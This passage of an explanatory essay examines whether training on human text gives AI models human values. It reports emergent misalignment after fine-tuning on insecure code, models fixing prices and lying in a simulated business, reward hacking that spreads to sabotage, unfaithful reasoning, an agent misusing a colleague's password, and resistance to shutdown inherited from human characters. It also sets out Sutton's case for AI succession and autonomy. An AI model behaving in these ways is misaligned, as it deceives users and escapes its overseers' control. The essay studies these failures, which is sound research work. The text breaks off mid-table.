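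### Could an AI discover morality by reasoning?

Some philosophers believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that people can discover them through careful reasoning. If so, an AI might use reasoning instead of human data to work out how to behave, and perhaps avoid human prejudice. This requires that moral truths exist, that the AI would find them, and that finding them would change what it did.

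In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against relying on the last of these. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could have this skill and know what morality required without being motivated to act on it.

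The formula for the theoretical agent AIXI keeps prediction and reward separate. Someone could change the reward from curing diseases to making paperclips, and the agent would predict and plan just as well.

A defender of moral reasoning might answer that some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people would agree with Parfit that the man's reasons are flawed, but the man could still be very good at planning. Bostrom's thesis depends only on this narrower planning ability, which is also the kind that reinforcement learning improves.

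The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is likely. Training might produce some goals much more often than others. An AI that learned from scratch would also have trouble checking whether its moral conclusions were correct. AlphaZero could test a new idea about chess by seeing whether it won. An agent can measure whether a policy reduces pain, but not whether pain is bad. Philosophers usually start from judgments they find hard to doubt, and an AI without human data would have to get its starting judgments elsewhere.

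### Do an AI's values have to be human?

Sutton questions whether people should try to give their values to AI at all. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was inevitable that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, would eventually take over from present-day humanity. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works.
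3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He sees this as a great achievement. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas people are now designing intelligent beings that could design others. He thinks people can choose to regard these beings as offspring and take pride in what they do. He is also open to change because he thinks humanity's record is poor, and he warns against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first".

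Sutton prefers cooperation between agents with different goals to making everyone share the same ones. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he calls this "decentralized cooperation" and wants it to include machines. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he considers it more robust than a common purpose. He had already argued in 2023 that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day, as reported by Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*

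This has some merit. People disagree about values, and an AI that permanently enforced the values of one company or one century could do great harm. Many values that were once widespread now seem appalling. But the four reasons concern who will have power, and they don't show that one successor would be as good as another. Sutton himself says succession could turn out well or badly. The first reason is also weaker than it seems, since governments with deep disagreements have still agreed to ban biological weapons.

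Byrnes objects that Sutton seems to see only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. People could also try to build an AI that cares about them. Patel put a gentler version of this objection to Sutton by comparing AI to children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's whole lives, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on, but he accepted that people teach their children general principles and added that change should be voluntary. For change to be voluntary, powerful AIs would have to accept it when people said no, even if they could easily get their way.

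## Does training on human data give a model human values?

A language model can write considerately without built-in social drives, because it learned to write from people, who are often considerate. Some researchers have concluded that human text can give an AI human values, or at least make it much safer than an agent trained only on rewards. Critics reply that a model can predict people well without caring about them, and that human writing is also full of deceit, cruelty and fear of death.

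Neither side doubts that language models learn a lot about what people value. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* with ETHICS, a collection of scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday morality, and found that models could predict many widely shared judgments. Models can learn this without being trained on people's preferences. *Uncovering latent human wellbeing in LLM embeddings* used the internal numbers of models without that training to tell which of two situations was more pleasant. The results were comparable with the 74.6% accuracy of BERT-large, an older model trained on all the ETHICS examples of this kind. It is harder to say what would make a model act on this knowledge.

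### Goals written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that a language model's knowledge helps a lot if designers build the right kind of system around the model. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly calls on a language model to reason about them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident has a written backstory and a growing list of memories. The language model picks out the important memories and drafts a plan for each day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election. He spent the day asking for votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

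Designers of a language agent don't have to turn their wishes into a formula. Researchers once wanted a reinforcement learning agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead. Designers could instruct a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model wouldn't count flipping the brick as success.

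Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this also helps with goal misgeneralisation. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys. They argue that a language agent that knew what keys were for would stop when it had enough. People could also read its plans, which would make a dangerous plan easier to catch.

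To estimate the effect on risk, they start from figures by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He put the chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI, if someone builds it, at about 10%:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.1$$

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, that something then sets off power-seeking in some systems, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second:

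$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

That is 0.05%, or 1.9% with more modest reductions. The reductions are their own illustrative judgments, so the calculation shows how much the argument would matter if it were right but doesn't support the argument.

One objection is that the language model might have goals of its own and slip them into the agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Their answer was reasonable in 2023, when programmers were wrapping extra software around chatbots. It is much less convincing now that developers train models specifically to work as agents.

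Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the agent has human values. The agent learns to understand instructions from human text, but its goal comes from whoever writes the instructions. The philosopher Yum objects that easily aligned agents would therefore be more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original paper claimed only to reduce the risk of people losing control.

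### Learning values before dangerous skills

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, arguing that human values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years (quoted in MikhailSamin, 2023, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*). Science can become far more complex because specialists divide it among themselves. On this view, an AI should learn morality before it learns enough to overpower anyone, and would then want to help people keep it moral as it became more capable.

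The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that this confuses two claims. He wrote that nobody had disputed that an AI could work out what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. According to Pope, he and Belrose were arguing that a network can easily learn values and also easily connect them to its decisions.

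Suppose raters reward a model for honest answers but misjudge two questions in every 100. A model that always answers honestly gets approval 98 times. A model that gives whatever answer the raters will approve gets it 100 times, but it has to predict their mistakes. A weak model may be able to learn only the honest rule, so training would connect honesty to its behaviour first, as Pope expects. Once the model was capable enough to learn the other rule, following that rule would get slightly more reward.

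Pope's argument therefore depends on early values keeping their influence. MikhailSamin doubts that they would, because a very capable agent could score well in training with almost any goal, so training would not favor keeping the old one. Training also corrects false beliefs in a way that it may not correct values. A network with false beliefs about physics will make bad predictions about physics, which training will improve, but a network that doesn't care about people may predict them as well as one that does.

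But a base model, as Byrnes points out, writes what it predicts a person would write, so it can write kindly without caring about anyone. Its behavior depends on which person it is predicting.

### One character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build on this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. People who talk to a chatbot are mostly dealing with this character.

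A model has to represent characters to predict text, because writing is full of people with motives. Marks and colleagues gave one of Claude's base models the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed to represent ambition and betrayal, which it had learned to do from human text.

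In this view, each example in later training is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a request and $y$ the response that training rewards, the idea resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Later training on a response makes the model more likely to play characters who would probably have given that response, and less likely to play others. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that later training does nothing else.

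Some of the evidence comes from odd mistakes. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why any training would have rewarded this claim, but a human shopkeeper might naturally write it.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. The pattern for "evil" breaks down into parts, such as those for psychological manipulation and insults, which also become active when the model reads human examples of these behaviors. Another pattern, which distinguishes assistant-like characters from others, already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

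If Marks and colleagues are right, human data can give a model something close to human values, because it can give the Assistant a decent person's character. But the data also contains every other kind of character. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as people sometimes do.

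Marks and colleagues see some advantage in the Assistant's resemblance to human characters. Researchers can use human examples of deception to find out how a network represents it, then look for the same pattern when the Assistant is speaking. A network trained from scratch, such as AlphaZero, has no human characters to draw on, so its way of pursuing goals need not resemble any person's. But Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. If some of it comes from the underlying network, the character is a less reliable guide to that behaviour.

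### From insecure code to hostility

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily a model's character can change. They trained models further on examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with code containing security holes. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their version of GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

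According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming. The effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

The persona selection model explains this fairly well. Suppose the Assistant is 95% likely to be honest and 5% likely to be malicious. An honest programmer leaves a security hole without telling the user 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

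$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72$$

If the user asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, both characters would write it, so the example is almost no evidence of which one the Assistant is. Developers can use this by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the behaviour no longer suggests a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

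The effect also occurs with traits other than malice. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The training apparently made the Assistant answer as if it were the 19th century.

Researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o that became more active in versions of the model that had turned hostile. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they weakened it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so training on the insecure code seems to have brought out a character the model had already learned.

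The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. That may be part of the cause, but it alone can't easily explain why the educational examples, which also trained the model to write insecure code, didn't have the same effect.

The code examples contained no arguments for cruelty and probably didn't remove any of the model's knowledge of right and wrong. Its behaviour changed anyway, which is good evidence that a model can know human values without following them. Still, about 80% of the answers were not misaligned, and saying that one would like to take over the world is very different from trying to do it.

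### Stories about AI

One of the first things a model learns in later training is that the Assistant is an AI. It may therefore draw on what people have written about AIs, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4. They started its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and left the sentence unfinished. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They consider it extremely unlikely that any of Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips, which are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. (The unfinished sentence practically asked for a villain, so this shows where the model found its villain and not that it had a secret goal.)

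In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects a model's behaviour. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights, about half as many as talkie has, and varied how much of the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI by adding synthetic documents and weighting them more heavily. More documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while more documents about aligned AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training as assistants reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

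This is stronger evidence about pretraining than the comparison between OLMo and T5, because Tice and colleagues deliberately changed the text and measured the effect. However, their models are small by current standards, and a test score may not predict what a more capable model would do when it had something to gain.

Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This suggests that knowing how a character behaves can be enough for a model to behave that way when it plays that character. Knowing about values could therefore lead a model to act on them, but only while it plays a character who has those values.

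Human characters may also be the wrong models for some of what people want from an AI. Nearly everyone in fiction and history wants to stay alive, so a character based on them would have a motive to resist being switched off, even if it was otherwise kind. Marks and colleagues mention traits that seldom appear in stories, such as comfort with being turned off, coordination with many copies of oneself and ease with having no lasting memory. They suggest that developers write new stories about AIs with these traits and add them to the training text.

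### Putting a price on lives

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure a model's values directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times over, and checked whether a single scale of values could account for the choices. On such a scale, each outcome has an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ that allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing A over B is

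$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a gap in value into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and if the square root is 1, a gap of 1 gives 84%.

Suppose a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. If its choices reflect a single scale of value, with the same normally distributed variation in every comparison, it should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it does so only half the time, no single scale fits its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single scale fitted the choices of more capable models better, and concluded that these models were developing increasingly coherent values.

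Some of those values were disturbing. The researchers used a model's choices between outcomes affecting different numbers of people to calculate how many lives in one country it treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That ratio may say as much about the method as about the model. Suppose the value of saving $N$ people from a given country is $a \ln N + b$, where $b$ depends on the country and $a$ reflects how much the number of people matters. The number of American lives equal in value to one Japanese life is then

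$$\exp\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right)$$

If the difference in $b$ is 0.23 and $a$ is 1, the answer is about 1.3. If $a$ is 0.1, the answer is about 10. In both cases, given the same spread as before, a model choosing between one American and one Japanese person would pick the Japanese person about 59% of the time. A slight preference can therefore look enormous if the model's choices depend too little on the number of people involved, as people's judgments of large disasters often do.

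A forced choice also gives the model no way to answer that all lives are worth the same. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas can change a model's answers. A scale that fits well is evidence that the model's choices are consistent, but the model could be consistent because it was imitating a consistent person. The choices were hypothetical, so they are closer to stated opinions than to conduct.

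Marks and colleagues tested a model's preferences without asking for its opinion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not its own reply. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model Claude was trained from usually gave heads and tails about equal chances. So the preference for the harmless task affected what the model wrote even outside the Assistant's answers, and pretraining alone had not produced it.

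### Whose values?

Talk of "human values" can hide the fact that people disagree. A base model learns from whoever wrote the most. Suppose the question is whether adults should live with their elderly parents. Writers in one country produce 90% of the text about it, and 30% of them say yes. Writers in another produce the other 10%, and 80% of them say yes. A model that predicts the whole collection will say yes 35% of the time:

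$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35$$

If the second country has three quarters of the people and its writers are typical of them, about 68% of people would say yes.

The distortion is probably worse for people who rarely publish, like the factory workers of 1870. Tests such as ETHICS won't reveal much of it, because they cover judgments that most people share. They can show that a model classifies stealing from a friend as wrong, but not which community's views its answers favor when two communities disagree about marriage or religion.

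Later training changes whose values the model expresses. If that training makes the Assistant a helpful professional, the model will tend to answer as such a person would, no matter how many monks, soldiers and farmers appear in its training text. The company training the model decides which answers to reward, and may write the character's principles itself. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new type of AI character. In their experiment, Tice and colleagues chose what kind of AI the added documents described.

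A finished chatbot may still be able to describe far more values than it acts on. It can often explain why a strict pacifist would refuse to fight in any war, and then give a user who asks about enlisting the kind of advice a career counsellor would give.

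## Do values learned from human text survive further reinforcement learning?

Developers train the leading chatbots on human text first and then apply reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls this the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning in language models.

A checking program evaluates only the answer, so it gives the same reward to a model that solves a problem honestly and to one that finds a way around it. If Byrnes is right, a language model's decency comes from imitating people, while an agent trained only on rewards would be indifferent to people. A model trained both ways could end up anywhere in between, depending on how much it retains of what it learned from human text. Much of the evidence is indirect because skills and writing habits are easier to measure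 than values.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers started with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. People still supplied the questions and correct answers, but no worked solutions.

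The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers that were correct and that kept the reasoning separate from the final result. Training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{SD}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

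On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as at the start.

This stage of training included no demonstrations of checking, but the pretraining data probably contained many. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a habit the base model already had and make it routine.

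R1-Zero also drifted away from normal human writing, sometimes switching between English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. The reward didn't depend on language, so it didn't discourage the mixing. Still, the model was combining two languages it had learned from people rather than inventing its own.

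DeepSeek did use a weak form of the human anchor, a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. But it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the penalty limited how fast the model could drift but not how far. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to leave it room to explore.

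### The price of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, for the public. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another model then rewrote more of it in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.

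The scores below, all percentages, show R1-Zero and three stages in the making of R1:

| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples only | Readable examples, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
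| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The readable version was better at programming and at following instructions, but it never caught up with R1-Zero on the science test or on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. The models also differed in other parts of their training, so these differences can't be attributed to readability alone. In a more controlled test, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without the language reward. With the reward, the model kept to one language, did about as well at mathematics and did slightly worse at programming. Readability therefore seems to lower scores only slightly, but a developer who cared only about scores would still have a reason to give it up.

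R1 often writes "I" when it reasons, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose R1's style because users found first-person reasoning more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that its liveliness mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering.

Readable reasoning matters for safety because people can check it for signs of a bad plan. A model can write its reasoning in English only because it learned English from people, and AlphaZero produces nothing comparable for a supervisor to read. But even readable reasoning can have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

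*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses two tests of a model's written reasoning. The first cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how much the model's answer changes. If a model chooses option B with 95% probability whether or not it has written any reasoning, the reasoning has hardly influenced the choice. The second measures whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on some tasks even though the reasoning scored poorly on both tests. On those tasks, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Rewarding only correct answers is therefore not enough to make a model's reasoning a reliable record of how it reached them.

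### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also removed the human questions. Their model invents programming exercises, tries to solve them, and learns from both activities. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code and checks the answer.

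The reward for inventing an exercise depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solves in six attempts out of eight earns 0.25, and one that it solves only once earns 0.875. Exercises that it always or never solves earn nothing. The exercises get harder as the model improves, so they serve the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in Go.

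Zhao and colleagues started the model with a single example, a program that returns its input, and they say that even this was unnecessary. Their best model in its size class averaged 50.4% on programming and mathematics tests, up from 40.2% before training. The best comparable model trained on human questions averaged 48.6%.

The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to this last stage. All the models began as pretrained language models, and how much they improved depended heavily on the starting model. A version of Alibaba's Qwen that specialised in code gained about 10 points overall, while a slightly larger Llama model from Meta gained about three. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would have almost no exercises to practise on.

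The Llama version also wrote, in one disturbing piece of reasoning, that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They observed several such cases and concluded that a system like theirs still needs human oversight.

The reward covered only the programming exercises and the format of the answers, not remarks about outsmarting people. The idea more likely came from human writing, much as Claude Opus 4's mention of paperclips did when it had to complete a sentence about its secret goal. But a few examples can't show whether the training made such remarks more common. To find out, someone would have to count how often the original Llama model made them on the same exercises.

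### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a base model can already do, more of what the model learned from people might survive. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for problem-solving in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem in $k$ attempts is

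$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and the harder one never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the easier one and have a 92% chance of solving the harder one, while the trained model would solve only the easier one.

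Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in a mathematics test than its trained version. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution from the base model for most of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

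They conclude that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. The direct evidence is fairly thin, since part of it is an analysis of answers to only two competition problems. They also leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the outcome. AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can, in principle, produce new strategies.

Results from 2026 point both ways. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, also found that training can make a model lose problems it used to solve. The losses were concentrated in problems that the base model solved only rarely. If a model finds a solution once in 100 attempts and training samples 16 attempts, all 16 will miss it about 85% of the time. Training then has nothing to reward on that problem, while changes made for other problems may push the solution out. Zhou's remedy was to keep the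 model close to its base on those problems and train it normally on the rest. This improved its results with both single and repeated attempts. (Yue and colleagues had tried a small penalty on all problems alike, which made repeated attempts less successful, so it seems to matter where the anchor applies.)

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from the usual training methods rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

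All these studies concern problems with correct answers. If training affects conduct in the same way, it could also remove good behaviour that a base model shows only occasionally, such as mentioning a side effect the user hasn't asked about. The program that checks the answers would not detect the loss.

### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied what models forget when they learn something new. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a larger model on picking up a can with a simulated robot arm. Some copies learned by imitating correct answers and others by reinforcement learning. At the same level of success on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability, and their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed.

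The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its base on the new task. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi$ the trained one, $x$ a question from the new task and $y$ a possible answer, the distance is the average over questions of

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

A small experiment shows why reinforcement learning and imitation change a model by different amounts. A network was given a picture of a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the one pictured was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose the picture shows a 4 and the network already answers "4". Reinforcement learning leaves that answer alone. Imitation might train the network to answer "0" instead, which is equally correct but requires a bigger change. Networks that had changed more also forgot more about an earlier task, recognising items of clothing.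 When the researchers picked the examples that required the least change, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how much the network changes than on which method is used.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that values learned from human text will last, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested skills and knowledge rather than values such as kindness. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Their training runs were also modest, whereas DeepSeek expected its model to move so far from its reference model over thousands of steps that the reference would need replacing. A method that preserves what a model learned from people would presumably preserve their prejudices too.

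There is also a more basic problem, which follows from their own theory. Suppose every answer either passes or fails. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning leads to the policy that always passes and is closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any set of probabilities, this is simply the starting model with the failures removed:

$$\pi^\dagger(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,R(y')}$$

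Here $R(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly 4% of the time, passes the tests by cheating 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. The trained model will solve the task honestly 80% of the time and cheat 20% of the time. On a harder task, where the base model solves it honestly only 0.1% of the time and still cheats 1% of the time, the trained model will cheat about 91% of the time.

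In both cases, training has kept the base model's ratio of honest to dishonest successes, and no other policy that always passes is closer to the base model. Yet a model that almost never cheated now cheats often. Staying close to a model of human writing therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because human writing includes cheating and the reward may select for it. The danger is greatest on tasks that are very hard to do honestly but easy to fake.

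### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also begin to misbehave in other situations. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks like those used for Anthropic's real products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began, for example, to cooperate with malicious requests and try to sabotage code.

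The researchers then trained the model with instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly didn't appear. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

The persona selection model can probably explain why permission to cheat makes a difference, as it did for the educational examples of insecure code. In human writing, cheating is a sign of a dishonest character mainly when it breaks the rules, so permission removes most of that implication.

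A system trained from scratch would not have learned to associate cheating with dishonesty. The program that paused Tetris forever had no concept of cheating, so nothing linked the trick to hostile behavior. Training on human text can turn a narrow fault into a broad one, but it also lets developers limit the damage by changing a few sentences. Because the researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat, the study shows that the spread is possible but not how often it happens.

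Rewards for helpfulness have a similar weakness. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, the reward came from another model that had learned to judge answers. R1's reward kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse, because it was learning to exploit flaws in the judging model. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This suggests that developers can't balance long training on mathematics with equally long training on kindness unless they have a judging model that is much harder to exploit.

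### Tracing misconduct to its cause

When an agent exceeds its authority in ordinary use, it is tempting to blame reinforcement learning for wearing away its human values. One incident can't show this. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent uses a colleague's password to get into a system it has no permission to enter. Several explanations are possible:

- Reinforcement learning may have rewarded finished repairs, whatever the agent did to finish them.
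- The agent may be imitating people, who also borrow passwords when they are in a hurry.
- The instructions may not have made clear which systems were off limits.
- The agent may have exceeded its authority no more often than older models did, but had more opportunities.

The agent's written reasoning may help to choose between these explanations, but only if it influenced what the agent did. Even then, the agent could have learned to make a remark such as "the user only cares about the result" either from rewards during reinforcement learning or from human text such as a novel.

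A better test would give the same task many times to copies of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. If misconduct became more common during training, but not when the researchers repeated the training with a reward that penalised it, the reward would be the likely cause. The base model would need some help to follow instructions, since it might otherwise show less misconduct only because it couldn't do the task. Outside researchers can run such tests on open models, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics. For closed models, they depend on the developer, who has the saved copies and the training records.

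## Can human values be kept while human biases are removed?

A developer who wants an AI to keep people's values and drop their biases has to tell the two apart. This is difficult because both shape what people do. Someone who orders cake every day may love cake, or may want to eat better and keep giving in to temptation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$ and includes all the person's errors:

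$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. If Ana always picks cake over fruit, for example, at least four explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she picks | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
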